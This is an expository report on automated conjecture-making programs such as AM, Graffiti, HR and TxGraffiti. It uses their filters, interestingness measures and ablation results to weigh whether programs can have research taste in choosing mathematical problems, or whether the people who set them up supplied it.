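# What conjecture-making programs show about automating the choice of research problems

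## How a program proposes conjectures, and what choosing a problem involves

In automated conjecturing, computer programs propose mathematical statements for people to prove or refute. Since the 1970s, such programs have discarded most of the statements they generate, using rules meant to keep the interesting ones, and mathematicians have published proofs of some of those that remain. Some researchers take this as evidence that a machine can have research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the work is done. Others answer that people supplied the taste when they chose the quantities, examples, targets and filters the programs use.

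This report relies mostly on four programs. AM, which Douglas Lenat described in the 1970s in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, starts from elementary ideas of set theory and follows some 250 rules of thumb to define and study new concepts. Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in Houston in the mid-1980s, looks for inequalities between numerical properties of mathematical objects, most often networks. HR, which Simon Colton developed in the late 1990s, builds new concepts from axioms or examples that a user supplies and conjectures links between them, guided by scores of how interesting each concept seems. TxGraffiti, described in Davila's *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024), fits simple inequalities to a table of stored examples and then removes the redundant inequalities. A score like HR's is called an interestingness measure, and programs compute it in different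 ways. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, surveys how five programs do it.

### Objects, invariants and bounds

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true but nobody has yet proved. In a 1742 letter to Euler, Goldbach proposed that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Larson and Van Cleemput (2015) used this conjecture to try out a conjecturing program in *Automated Conjecturing I*, computers had confirmed it up to at least 4 × 10¹⁴, but nobody had proved it.

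An object is one of the examples that a program stores and checks conjectures against. It can be a whole number, a matrix, or a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. An invariant is a quantity computed from an object. The integer 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and one prime divisor (2), and both counts are invariants. One invariant of a graph is its independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Another is its radius, which is found by counting the steps from each vertex to the one farthest from it and taking the smallest count. In a ring of five vertices, the independence number and the radius are both 2.

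A bound is a statement that one quantity is never larger, or never smaller, than an expression built from others. One of Graffiti's best-known conjectures is that the radius of a connected graph is never larger than its independence number. Larson and Van Cleemput credit the first proof to Paul Erdős and two colleagues. The ring of five vertices meets this bound exactly. A star with one centre and five outer vertices has radius 1 and independence number 5, so for that graph the bound is true but not very informative. In *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, Fajtlowicz's former student Ermelinda DeLaVina measures how informative a bound is by its touch number, which is the number of stored objects that meet it exactly.

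Checking a bound against stored objects does not prove it, because a graph added to the table later may be a counterexample. Davila calls a bound "table-true" when no stored object contradicts it and keeps the word "theorem" for statements with a formal proof.

### Seven decisions

Problem selection means the decisions that lead to working on one research question rather than another. Automated conjecturing involves seven such decisions, and much of the dispute is over who or what makes each one.

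1. The field. Larson and Van Cleemput are graph theorists, and they tried their program on matrix theory and number theory partly because neither of them had special knowledge there.
2. The quantities, meaning the invariants that the program can compute. Most of those in the first Goldbach run went in merely because Sage, the mathematical software the two were using, already had them.
3. The examples. Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session with the early Graffiti. DeLaVina's successor program, Graffiti.pc, often works from more than a million.
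4. The target, the quantity to bound, and whether from above or below. For Goldbach's conjecture Larson and Van Cleemput chose the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes. Any lower bound on that count that stays above zero would settle the conjecture, so nearly any output was going to matter to somebody. Graffiti also once made conjectures about line segments in triangles, and these started no research; Larson and Van Cleemput's main explanation is that nobody had been looking for bounds on those lengths.
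5. The generation of candidates: which operations combine the invariants, into what shapes, and in what order. In the 1980s Graffiti compared single invariants or sums of two. Later versions could build arbitrary algebraic expressions.
6. The filter, a rule by which the program discards candidates.
7. The final pick, when a person reads the surviving list and decides what to announce or work on. DeLaVina re-ran the 1980s Graffiti with 19 invariants and 164 graphs; it reported 23 conjectures, and by her count six were interesting. Fajtlowicz gave two reasons for not announcing more of Graffiti's output: he could not estimate the value of the conjectures, and he did not want to circulate too many that were true but trivial.

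Before a run, people fix the setup, which consists of the field, the objects, the invariants, the operations and the target. The filter is usually part of the code and stays the same from run to run. Uptake follows the final pick and is what other researchers do with a proposed conjecture, whether they prove it, refute it, build on it or ignore it.

Larson and Van Cleemput's remarks support both sides of the dispute. In a 2017 conference summary, also titled *Automated Conjecturing I*, they argue that a successful conjecturing program needs no rules specific to its field, and say they found their invariants and targets by paging through reference books, which anyone could do. They also hold that no external criterion determines the value of mathematical research, and that the only way to learn that value is to ask the people who do and use mathematics. Someone who pages through a book to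 learn which bounds experts want is relying on the experts' taste, even if doing so takes no expertise. Larson and Van Cleemput leave open whether finding out what experts want could also be automated.

### Why a program needs a filter

A computer can produce true statements far faster than anyone can read them. The logician Hao Wang found this out in the summer of 1958 at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, where he wrote three programs for the IBM 704. The first proved over 200 theorems from the opening chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, in under three minutes of computing time. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) then raised what he called a natural question, whether a machine that can prove theorems can also select which theorems to prove.

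Program II was his attempt. It worked in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It first wrote out all 651 formulas of exactly six symbols that used only the letters P, Q and R. Of these, 289 were basic and the other 362 were the same formulas with the letters renamed. It then joined formulas in pairs into longer statements and tested them. Wang gave it a few "principles of triviality", which made it skip statements that only renamed the letters of another, pairs in which one formula was already a theorem, and most pairings of a formula with itself. It wrote the remaining statements to tape if they passed the test.

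Each hour, the program tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. A complete run would have taken about 40 hours and formed about half a million statements, around 36,000 of them theorems. After a few hours, Wang had so many theorems that he did not try to analyse them.

He attributed part of the flood to the way the program built its statements. Each amounted to two formulas joined by "or", and statements of that form are theorems much more often than arbitrary ones. With three letters, he estimated, about one in ten is a theorem, against one in 256 arbitrary statements. The way the program generated candidates therefore made them harder to filter. He also proposed better tests. A theorem might count as "deep" if it is short to state but has only long proofs. Another test might keep the expressions that appear often in a large mass of proofs, though he called this criterion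 slippery because which proofs are in the mass may be an accident of how the machine worked. He judged selecting interesting conjectures less easy to mechanize than proof, and he doubted that anyone would easily find a mechanical test that accounted for what would become central as well as for what had come before.

Fajtlowicz ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s. An early version of Graffiti was nicknamed "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after Goethe's apprentice whose enchanted brooms flood the house. Larson and Van Cleemput use the name for the general problem of cutting too many candidate conjectures down to a list that a person can read. Fajtlowicz tried several filters before arriving, around 1991, at the one that much of the later work relies on.

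### The Dalmatian heuristic

Fajtlowicz's filter, the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps a bound only if it holds for every stored object and is stronger than all stored bounds on at least one. Suppose a program is looking for lower bounds on an invariant α. It has n stored objects and a list of accepted bounds b₁, …, bᵣ, which is empty at the start. It accepts a new candidate b only if b ≤ α for all n objects and, for at least one of them, b is greater than every bound on the list.

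- Truth test: b(O) ≤ α(O) for every stored object O.
- Significance test: for at least one stored object O, b(O) is larger than every one of b₁(O), …, bᵣ(O). At that object the candidate comes closer to the true value than anything accepted so far.

If b passes both, it enters the store. The program then rechecks the older bounds and keeps only those that still give the single best value for at least one object. For upper bounds, the inequalities reverse and "largest" becomes "smallest". Fajtlowicz called the idea behind the two tests the Principle of the Strongest Conjecture: make the strongest conjecture for which you know no counterexample.

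After the removal step, the program can have no more conjectures than stored objects. Each remaining bound must be strictly better than all the others on at least one stored object, and two bounds cannot both be strictly best on the same object. If there are two stored objects and three bounds, for example, the program deletes at least one bound.

Under this heuristic, the program can also stop once every object has a stored bound that is exact for it, because no further candidate can improve on the store. If that never happens, the user has to set a time limit or another cut-off. Fajtlowicz's version tested significance before truth, and it saved superseded bounds on a separate list in case a counterexample later refuted the bounds that had replaced them. According to DeLaVina, Fajtlowicz meant the whole list of conjectures to be read as one larger conjecture, that the target always equals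 the largest of the listed lower bounds.

One refinement is to look for counterexamples to the surviving bounds, add them to the stored objects and run the program again, so that it learns from its mistakes in a limited sense. Another, which the mathematician Barry Mazur suggested to Larson and Van Cleemput, is to store known theorems before the run begins. A candidate must then give a better bound than those theorems on at least one object to be accepted, so the program can no longer rediscover them.

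The number of conjectures cannot exceed the number of stored objects, so each added counterexample raises the limit. Larson and Van Cleemput had this problem when they looked for bounds on the gap between the number of primes up to x and Li(x), a smooth function that approximates it. They started from a single integer and added counterexamples until they had 200 of them and 71 conjectures. They stopped there because they thought no expert would read 71 conjectures as carefully as a handful. The Riemann Hypothesis, a central open problem in mathematics, is equivalent to the claim that the gap never exceeds √x·ln x (for x from about 2 upwards). To shorten the list, they kept only the bounds at or below that curve for every integer from 3 to 1,000,000, which left three. The Dalmatian heuristic had guaranteed that each of the 71 conjectures was informative about some stored number, but choosing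 the ones a number theorist might want took knowledge of the Riemann Hypothesis.

### A run on the numbers 5 and 16

Larson and Van Cleemput illustrate the heuristic with a small example in which the program looks for lower bounds on π(x), the number of primes no larger than x. The stored objects are the numbers 5 and 16. There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and six up to 16 (add 7, 11 and 13), so a perfect set of bounds would give 3 for x = 5 and 6 for x = 16. The program builds expressions from three invariants: the sum of a number's decimal digits, its number of distinct prime factors and its number of divisors. It can square an expression, add two expressions, or add 1. It tries the plain invariants first, then their squares, then the sums of pairs.

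| | Candidate lower bound for π(x) | At 5 (π = 3) | At 16 (π = 6) | Outcome | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum of digits | 5 | 7 | fails truth test | empty |
| 2 | distinct prime factors | 1 | 1 | accepted | distinct prime factors |
| 3 | divisors | 2 | 5 | accepted | divisors |
| 4 | (sum of digits)² | 25 | 49 | fails truth test | divisors |
| 5 | (distinct prime factors)² | 1 | 1 | true, fails significance test | divisors |
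| 6 | (divisors)² | 4 | 25 | fails truth test | divisors |
| 7 | sum of digits + distinct prime factors | 6 | 8 | fails truth test | divisors |
| 8 | sum of digits + divisors | 7 | 12 | fails truth test | divisors |
| 9 | distinct prime factors + divisors | 3 | 6 | accepted | distinct prime factors + divisors |

The program stores candidate 2 because the store is empty. Candidate 3, the number of divisors, gives 2 and 5, compared with 1 and 1 for candidate 2, so the program stores it and deletes candidate 2, which is no longer best for either number. Candidate 5 is true of both numbers but doesn't improve on the number of divisors for either. Candidate 9 gives exactly 3 and 6, so it replaces the number of divisors and the run ends. The program conjectures that for every whole number x, the number of distinct prime factors of x plus the number of its divisors is at most π(x).

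The conjecture is false, and 6 is a counterexample: it has two distinct prime factors and four divisors, a total of six, but there are only three primes up to 6. Candidate 2, which the program rejected, holds for every whole number, because each distinct prime factor of x is itself a prime no larger than x. However, it is useless for estimating how many primes there are. Following the Principle of the Strongest Conjecture, the heuristic gave up this bound for a stronger one that happened to hold for two examples. If 6 is added to the store and the program goes through the same nine candidates again, the truth test rejects every one except candidate 2. That bound is not exact at any of the three stored numbers, so the program would have to continue past the ninth candidate.

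Larson and Van Cleemput had fixed nearly everything before the run started. They had chosen number theory as the field, 5 and 16 as the examples, the three invariants as the quantities, and lower bounds on π(x) as the target. They had also settled the three operations, the order in which candidates would come up, and the filter, with its two tests, removal step and stopping rule. The program evaluated nine expressions at two numbers and compared the results. Only one conjecture survived, so nobody had to choose among several. A real run has far too many expressions to go through by hand, and the user does not know which will survive, but the user and the program divide the work in the same way.

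Even the order of the candidates affected the result. Larson and Van Cleemput's actual program tries expressions in order of complexity. An operation on one expression counts as one and an operation that joins two counts as two, so the program would try "add 1" before any sum of two invariants. In that order, the run on 5 and 16 reaches "divisors plus 1" first, which also gives 3 and 6, and the program stops there with a different conjecture. The two expressions agree on 5 and 16 only because each number has exactly one distinct prime factor, and they differ at 6.

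## The case that the programs mechanized research taste

Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti mainly to find out what makes a conjecture good, according to DeLaVina, who helped him write the later versions. He put his answers into the program as rules, and by 1986 the rules for deleting true but trivial or dull conjectures took up more than half the code. If rules like these, fixed by a person before the run, can separate the conjectures mathematicians want from the ones they don't, then at least part of research taste is a procedure that a machine can carry out. The case rests mainly on this argument, which still has backers. FirstPrinciples, which employs Davila, describes deciding what is worth proving as a creative phase that lay largely beyond automation until recently.

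### Fajtlowicz's rules

The 1980s version of Graffiti first listed every inequality of a few simple forms that held for all its stored graphs. It then applied one or more rules to the list, which the user picked by name.

The rule irin deletes any conjecture that follows from others by transitivity. In DeLaVina's re-run, 52 inequalities held for every graph, and irin cut them to 23, including her six interesting ones. One it removed was that a graph's radius is at most its bipartite number, which is the largest number of vertices one can pick so that they fall into two groups with no edge inside either. This follows from two others on the list, that the radius is at most the independence number and that the independence number is at most the bipartite number. But irin works only with the invariants in the table, so it kept the claim that the diameter (the greatest distance between any two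 vertices) is at most the bipartite number. That claim follows from a stronger bound, but the invariant in that bound was not in the table.

Another rule, cncl, deals with sums. It deletes conjectures such as "the radius is at most the diameter plus the number of edges", where a quantity on the left is never larger than one of those on the right. When DeLaVina added sums of invariants to the table, 4,214 inequalities held for every graph. Cncl reduced them to 152 and irin to 115, so the two rules removed over 97 per cent before anyone read them. DeLaVina set aside the ones she recognised as known or trivial and sent the other 92 to Fajtlowicz, who marked five in less than half an hour. DeLaVina added two more. Within days, she and a colleague had refuted two of the seven.

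Echo filters conjectures about a special class of graphs. The user names the class and a wider class that contains it, and echo deletes every conjecture that also holds throughout the wider one. For example, a conjecture about triangle-free graphs (graphs in which no three vertices are all neighbours of one another) survives only if it fails for at least one graph with triangles in the wider class. A variant, eiff, keeps a conjecture only if it holds for no more than a user-chosen share of the wider class.

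DeLaVina's largest test of echo used 117 invariants. Of 1,574 inequalities that held for the stored triangle-free graphs, irin kept 342 and echo kept 94. She then kept the 61 that were exact for at least nine stored graphs, checked them against about 22,500 small triangle-free graphs, and found counterexamples to 42. Of the remaining 19, two were easy to prove and eight were trivially true, leaving nine to list as conjectures. She warns that the run was not typical, since Fajtlowicz used fewer invariants and would have added counterexamples and started again much sooner. Even so, the rules she tested were far better at removing redundant statements than at removing false or trivial ones.

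Of these rules, Beagle comes closest to a theory of what makes a conjecture interesting. It prefers conjectures that relate quantities of unlike kinds. Fajtlowicz gave each invariant a name that recorded how it was built up, and the names formed trees. The maximum and minimum degree of a graph both branch from its list of degrees (the number of edges at each vertex), so they are two steps apart. The distance between invariants in separate trees is the sum of their depths. For example, a graph's maximum degree is at distance 5 from the girth, or shortest cycle length, of its complement, which has the same vertices and exactly the missing edges. Fajtlowicz tried several ways of measuring distance, and this is one that DeLaVina found in the code.

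DeLaVina ran beagle on her list of 23 conjectures with different minimum distances. It kept 18 at distance 4, ten at 5, three at 6 and none at 8. The ten kept at distance 5 included four of the six she had counted as interesting, so the interesting share rose from about a quarter to two fifths. The two interesting conjectures it dropped were easy to prove. The four it kept included the bound on the radius that Erdős and his colleagues proved, a similar bound on average distance that Fan Chung proved, and one that was still open as far as DeLaVina knew in 2004. So a rule about the names of quantities matched a mathematician's judgement to some extent. But the sample is tiny, there was only one judge, and she singled out distance 5 only after trying the other values.

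In 1990 Fajtlowicz also tried to automate the definition of special classes of graphs for the program to make conjectures about, which users had done until then. His new procedure, Whatever, took relations that were exact for a certain percentage of the stored graphs. It made the graphs that met each relation a new class, unless they matched a class it already had. One class it found was the graphs whose smallest eigenvalue (a number computed from the table of which vertices are neighbours) occurs only once. Automating this decision again led to a very large number of conjectures. Whatever made even more than its predecessor, Forever, which produced 374 in about an hour when DeLaVina re-ran it. Fajtlowicz soon abandoned both procedures, and his public list includes no conjecture from either.

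The Dalmatian heuristic then made most of the older rules unnecessary. A bound that follows by transitivity from stored bounds cannot improve on them for any object, so it fails the significance test and irin is redundant. DeLaVina found that cncl and beagle were rarely useful, and only echo stayed as an option. For people who hold that taste is mechanizable, this matters more than any single run, because Fajtlowicz began with separate hunches about what makes a conjecture dull, and the Principle of the Strongest Conjecture covered nearly all of them.

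### One filter for many fields

Graffiti's conjecture-making code uses only a table of numbers, whatever the rows stand for, so Fajtlowicz expected it to work in any field. In 1990 he tested this on elementary geometry. To build the new table, DeLaVina, Fajtlowicz and another student wrote code that generated polygons and computed their invariants. By that summer, the conjecture-making code from the 1980s was producing geometry conjectures with its filters unchanged.

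Larson claims in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making* that Graffiti's methods apply to any objects that a computer can represent, mathematical or not. As an example, he says that one of Graffiti's conjectures about fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, led him and Fajtlowicz to find that a small independence number was the best predictor of a fullerene's stability then known. Larson is describing his own result, but chemists do care about stability, and nobody had put that property into the program.

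Larson and Van Cleemput ran their program on numbers, matrices, graphs and the positions of a game. They concluded that a discovery heuristic can work in many areas of mathematics, that a few examples can be enough for good conjectures, that programs should aim at questions mathematicians already have, and that developers need no expertise in the field.

Larson and Van Cleemput argue for the filter without using a score of interestingness. Suppose mathematicians want upper bounds on some quantity. The program starts with the best known theorem, which gives 10 for one stored object whose true value is 7. A candidate that gives 8 for this object and holds for all the others passes both tests. If somebody proves it, mathematicians will know more about that object. Larson and Van Cleemput conclude that the conjecture is interesting, in the sense that its truth would advance existing theory.

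That guarantee holds but is fairly weak, because an improvement on one object may be of no use anywhere else. The argument also starts from a quantity that people already want to bound, and it covers only objects with natural numerical invariants. Larson and Van Cleemput point out that some objects, such as arbitrary topological spaces, have no obvious ones.

In his survey, Larson addresses the question of value by counting a statement as a research conjecture only if it is new and settling it would help with an existing mathematical question. He is wary of using publication as the test, because a mathematician may work on a problem for the same reason she does a crossword. By his definition, AM never made a research conjecture despite its hundreds of rules, and he infers that a conjecturing program does not need large numbers of heuristics. This supports the idea that selection can be simple.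 But Larson also finds that the successful programs were designed to address existing mathematical questions, and his definition relies on questions that people had already asked.

### HR and the objection that people supply the concepts

An obvious objection is that Graffiti's users supply every invariant it works with. HR is the best answer because it makes its own concepts. Colton and colleagues report that HR, starting with only the axioms of group theory, re-invented Abelian groups, cyclic groups, the centre of a group and the orders of elements. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, subject to three axioms. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition.

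HR stores each concept as a table of the objects that fit it. Ten production rules turn old tables into new ones. One rule takes the complement, so that a table of even numbers would give a table of odd numbers. Others make a concept narrower or wider, or combine two concepts, as "even" and "square" combine into "even square". A single concept often leads to about 20 new ones, and any two can merge into a third, so the number grows explosively. HR therefore scores its concepts and builds next on the one with the highest score. When it explores a field with no particular task, the score can include three measures:

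- Parsimony favours concepts with small tables, because they give short descriptions of each object.
- Novelty compares the way a concept sorts the objects into categories with the ways that HR has already produced. The more often a sorting has come up, the lower the score.
- Complexity is, despite its name, a score for simplicity. It falls as the number of older concepts used in building the new one rises.

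The total is a weighted sum. The user sets the weights before the run, according to the kind of concept they are looking for, and does not interrupt or alter the search after that. AM's user, by contrast, could stop the program at any moment and name a concept, and the rest of the search would then tend to center on it.

HR makes a conjecture when a new concept has exactly the same table as an old one. For groups, it builds the concept of an element a for which a∗a = a, and this table matches the one for the identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. HR conjectures that the two concepts are the same and splits this into two statements, that the identity has this property and that no other element does. If neither follows easily from earlier results, HR passes them to Otter, a theorem prover, which proves both easily. When Otter fails, HR sends the conjecture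 to MACE, a program that searches for a counterexample. If MACE finds one, HR adds it to its examples and recalculates every concept and score. HR also looks for stronger statements, so before it accepts "P and R together imply Q", it tries to prove that P alone or R alone is enough.

HR rates a proved conjecture by the length of its proof, and it rates any conjecture relating two concepts as surprising if it built those concepts in different ways. It then raises the scores of concepts that appear in highly rated conjectures, so it builds on them more.

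HR's biggest success by 2000 was in number theory, where it identified 14 integer sequences missing from the *Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, the standard catalogue. A mathematician had defined one of them in 1990, and Colton and colleagues believed the others were new. HR also found theorems about these sequences, for example that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, so is the number of divisors. The divisors of 16 add up to 31, and there are five of them. In group theory, a user can give HR a classification of groups and ask for a function that reproduces it. When asked for a function that gives a different value for each of the eight groups with up to six elements, HR found one that counts the triples (a, b, c) for which a∗b = c and b∗c = a. The count is 1, 4, 3 and 5 for the groups with one, two, three and five elements, 8 and 16 for the two with four, and 12 and 18 for the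 two with six.

In the group example the user chose the goal, so the program needed no taste beyond measuring its distance from that goal. The sequences are better evidence of taste because nobody asked for them in particular. Their absence from the catalogue is an outside check that they were new, but not that they were worth having. Colton makes this distinction in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. He says that inventing a new concept in number theory is fairly easy, but that mathematicians are unlikely to call it a discovery unless it has interesting properties or some application. One conjecture that he reached by automated theory formation had enough substance to need a proof. It was that no perfect number is refactorable. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 does. A refactorable number is divisible by the number of its divisors, as 8 is by four.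 Colton checked the conjecture by computer on a range of perfect numbers and then proved it.

Colton and colleagues also describe how the role of HR's complexity measure grew. At first, they used it only to shorten the output for readers. Later it guided the search, and later still it determined which concepts HR could build at all. On the view that taste can be mechanized, each step moves work from the reader to the program. Colton and colleagues do not go that far. They found similar measures in five programs, including novelty, surprise and comprehensibility, but they say that interestingness in automated mathematics differs in many ways from interestingness in ordinary mathematics. A program usually has to score a concept as soon as it appears, whereas mathematicians may not learn its worth until much later.

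### Simon, Csikszentmihalyi and the finding of problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the most general version of the case. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important theorem. More than forty years later, Colton reviewed the prediction and concluded that no theorem had yet met that description, though computers had discovered important conjectures and proved well-known results.

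In a 1985 address to the American Psychological Association, Simon argued that BACON, a program that derives scientific laws from data, deserved to be called creative because it could reproduce discoveries such as Kepler's and Newton's laws. He held that creative thinking, in people as well as machines, is problem solving of the kind computers do when they search using rules of thumb. If so, finding a problem is also problem solving. A researcher uses rules of thumb to search through possible questions and keeps the ones that pass some test. Taste would then consist of the rules and the test, with no separate faculty that a machine would lack.

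The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (1988), in *Motivation and Creativity*, called Simon's claim a mystification, partly because the programs did not realistically reproduce the conditions at the start of a discovery. BACON received the data from which Kepler's third law follows, so somebody had already chosen its problem by settling which quantities were worth relating. Csikszentmihalyi's earlier research also gave him reason to resist the claim. In the 1960s, he and Jacob Getzels had watched art students at work on a task. According to the MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, some students treated the task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time finding and formulating a problem first.

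His other argument is about what makes something creative. In a chapter from the same year, which he reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), he attributes to Simon the premise that if one of two indistinguishable things is creative, the other must be too. He answers that a forger could copy a Rembrandt perfectly, but only Rembrandt changed what painters could do. For Csikszentmihalyi, creativity takes a person who varies what a culture has passed on and a field of experts who judge the variation worth keeping.

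Simon responded, and Csikszentmihalyi replied with *Solving a Problem Is Not Finding a New One*. Neither seems to have persuaded the other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes a 1992 remark in which Simon was still pointing to programs that make scientific discoveries "in humanoid ways".

Conjecturing programs are a better example for Simon's case than BACON was. The argument from forgery works against rediscoveries, which include everything of note that AM produced and HR's Abelian groups, but not against a new Graffiti conjecture that experts then chose to prove. Graffiti also produced the question of whether the radius is at most the independence number itself, rather than getting it from Fajtlowicz. He did supply both quantities and the graphs, so Csikszentmihalyi's other objection still applies one level up, because people had decided where the program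 would look for problems.

A defender of Simon can reply that people are in much the same position. Csikszentmihalyi himself says that the information behind a new idea exists long before the person who has the idea. He writes that the questions behind Röntgen's discovery of X-rays and Fleming's of penicillin were already present in their fields. Graph theorists also inherit the radius and the independence number, but they can ask whether these are the right quantities to study. HR can do something like this when it builds new concepts and drops poor ones, but it judges them only by measures and weights that people gave it.

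### What has to be true

For the case to succeed, the filters must do more than remove junk. They must keep conjectures that people who work in the field consider better than most of those discarded. DeLaVina's run with beagle made this kind of comparison on 23 conjectures, and the result favoured the rule. But Fajtlowicz repeatedly wrote, in papers about the 1980s program, that he could not estimate the value of what it produced.

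Taste is a judgement made in advance, so a measure such as HR's novelty or surprise also has to give higher scores, when conjectures first appear, to those that later turn out to matter. A rule that only recognises redundancy, as irin does, could do so perfectly without predicting which conjectures will matter.

Finally, the case requires that whatever people still do be either routine or possible to mechanize in the same way. Larson and Van Cleemput defend the claim that it is routine when they say that a developer needs no expertise. Simon's view implies that it can be mechanized, since choosing the quantities, the target and the weights would be one more search with its own rules of thumb. Graffiti's history includes one small trial of this second idea, a procedure that defined its own classes of graphs. Fajtlowicz dropped the procedure because it made too many conjectures.

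## The case that people supplied the taste

This dispute first became sharp with the program AM. In *AM*, his Stanford doctoral thesis, Lenat (1976) reported that the program started from sets and lists, without the concept of number, and went on to find the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. He concluded that a few hundred rules of thumb can guide the invention of worthwhile concepts. If he is right, the rules contain a good deal of taste. Doubters point to what Lenat put into AM before a run and what he did during it.

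### How AM worked

AM began with 115 concepts, such as sets, union, equality and composition (applying one operation to the result of another). It stored each concept as a record with 25 slots for things like its definition, examples of it and conjectures about it. Most slots were blank at the start. AM only filled in or checked slots, but doing so could create a new concept with its own blank slots.

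As many as 4,000 jobs could be waiting at once, so AM ranked them in a list called the agenda and always did the top one. The rules of thumb put jobs on the agenda and attached reasons to each job, with a number for the strength of each reason. AM combined these numbers into a priority, giving the most weight to reasons that concerned the concept. Each concept also had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, and Lenat set the starting values by hand.

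AM reached the prime numbers in several steps. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its rules was that a test may be worth loosening if things fail it ten times as often as they pass, so AM loosened equality and got "has the same length as". Another rule replaced all lists of the same length with one standard list, and these standard lists served as the whole numbers. AM then defined addition and multiplication, reversed multiplication to get factorization, and picked out the numbers with the fewest factors, which are the primes. It came to Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes and examining the sums.

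Lenat points out that AM's rules proposed jobs for it to consider, whereas the rules in most search programs discard bad options. A game-playing program usually has a generator of legal moves, so removing a rule leaves it with more moves to consider. Removing a rule from AM left it with fewer jobs, because it had no such generator and could only consider jobs that some rule had proposed. Lenat notes that AM counted a reason as good only if a rule had marked it so, and that the rules therefore needed to be plausible, preferably ones that experts use.

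### Where AM's interest came from

Some of AM's rules for estimating interest depended on the concept itself. A concept scored well if all its examples had some rare property, and badly if several attempts turned up few examples. A chain of two operations scored well if it had an interesting property that neither operation had alone. Other rules depended on a concept's connections, such as whether it was closely related to a very interesting one. Colton and colleagues counted 43 rules for judging how interesting a concept was, and 33 of them derived its interest from that of something else.

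Some of that interest came from the other ten rules and some from Lenat's Worth numbers, but the user could also add interest by naming a concept, and the 33 rules then spread it to related concepts. Colton and colleagues give the example that if Lenat showed an interest in division, AM became much more likely to find the function that counts a number's divisors, and then the primes, which have exactly two divisors. They also point out that AM could invent only about 170 concepts, because each took up so much space, and conclude that it relied heavily on its user to find interesting ones in such a short search.

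The count of 33 does not establish how much AM depended on its user, though. A concept can be worth studying because it is connected to another one, and this is often the best reason mathematicians have. HR also passes interest from one concept to another, and nobody steers it during a run.

Lenat's own accounts differ on how much AM relied on people. In a footnote to the thesis, he says that AM made its discoveries "working by itself, with a human being observing its behavior". Colton and colleagues quote him as saying that users could "kick AM in one direction or another" and that the best examples of AM at work needed a human developer to complete them. An estimate in the thesis partly reconciles these accounts. When Lenat guided AM, it made its usual discoveries about twice as fast, along with a few that it would not otherwise have made. If the estimate is right, steering helped AM, but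 AM did not need it to reach the primes.

Naming a concept could also give it a meaning it did not have in the program. Haase (1987), who was building a successor to AM at MIT, examined how AM arrived at numbers in *Discovery Systems*. AM produced standard lists, in which every element was the symbol T. Haase argues that AM had only a set of particular lists, and that Lenat connected the list of five Ts with the class of all lists of five things when he named the set "Numbers". The rule that made the lists couldn't do anything further with its own results, and AM used it only once.

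### What Lenat changed, and what happened

Lenat tested whether AM depended on the starting Worth values he had chosen, which ran from 100 to 600. When he reset them all to 200, roughly the average, AM made mostly the same major discoveries in the same order, but each discovery took about three times as long, and AM wandered for long periods in between. He then kept every concept's Worth at 200 for the whole run, including concepts that AM created, so that none could gain value. This made AM about five times slower, and it jumped between unrelated topics.

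Lenat also changed how AM chose jobs from the agenda. When it picked at random from the top 20 or so, each major discovery took about three times as much computing time. In the harshest test, AM kept every job that any rule proposed, however poor, and picked at random from all of them, with the starting Worths again set to 200. It became at least a hundred times slower, and Lenat judged that its apparent intelligence had collapsed. These results favour the view that the rules contained some taste, because AM needed the ranking they produced but did not need finely tuned starting values.

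Removing a single concept, Equality, did more damage than resetting all the values. AM never reached numbers or rediscovered equality. It spent its time on varieties of lists and sets, and produced many results that Lenat found boring. When he added the Cartesian product, which is the set of all pairs with one member from each of two sets, AM found multiplication by a new route and spent even longer exploring it. Lenat concluded that AM might be more specialized than he had expected, and could perhaps advance along only one or two main lines if it had to make well-known discoveries often.

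Lenat ran these tests himself and decided what counted as a major discovery. Still, the result with Equality went against his hopes, which makes it more believable. It suggests the 115 concepts did much to determine what AM could explore. He had better results when he added a couple of dozen plane geometry concepts, and reported that AM was almost as productive there. But it had no way to use diagrams, and he says it was bound to propose some implausible conjectures.

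Lenat recommends collecting heuristic rules by analysing past discoveries, and he added some of AM's rules to fix specific problems. He describes heuristics as often "merely compiled hindsight", and says that AM's performance got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. This decline suggests that the rules captured taste for an area of mathematics that people had already explored, rather than taste in general.

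### Ritchie and Hanna's critique, and the role of Lisp

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article also titled *AM*, used the program to illustrate a wider problem in artificial intelligence. They argued that researchers were building impressive programs without always making the theory behind them clear, which gave others little to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". This matters to the dispute over taste because nobody can credit AM's discoveries to the rules in the thesis without knowing how those rules correspond to the code.

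In drafting his reply, Lenat admitted to some sloppiness and strongly agreed with the call for better reporting, though he wished his critics had picked a different program. His thesis listed 242 rules, but he said the code contained about 150 because he had often combined several into one large piece. He maintained that he had described the control structure correctly. He also said that a fundamental source of AM's power lay at a lower level, where the program wrote tiny pieces of Lisp, its programming language, and tested them on examples.

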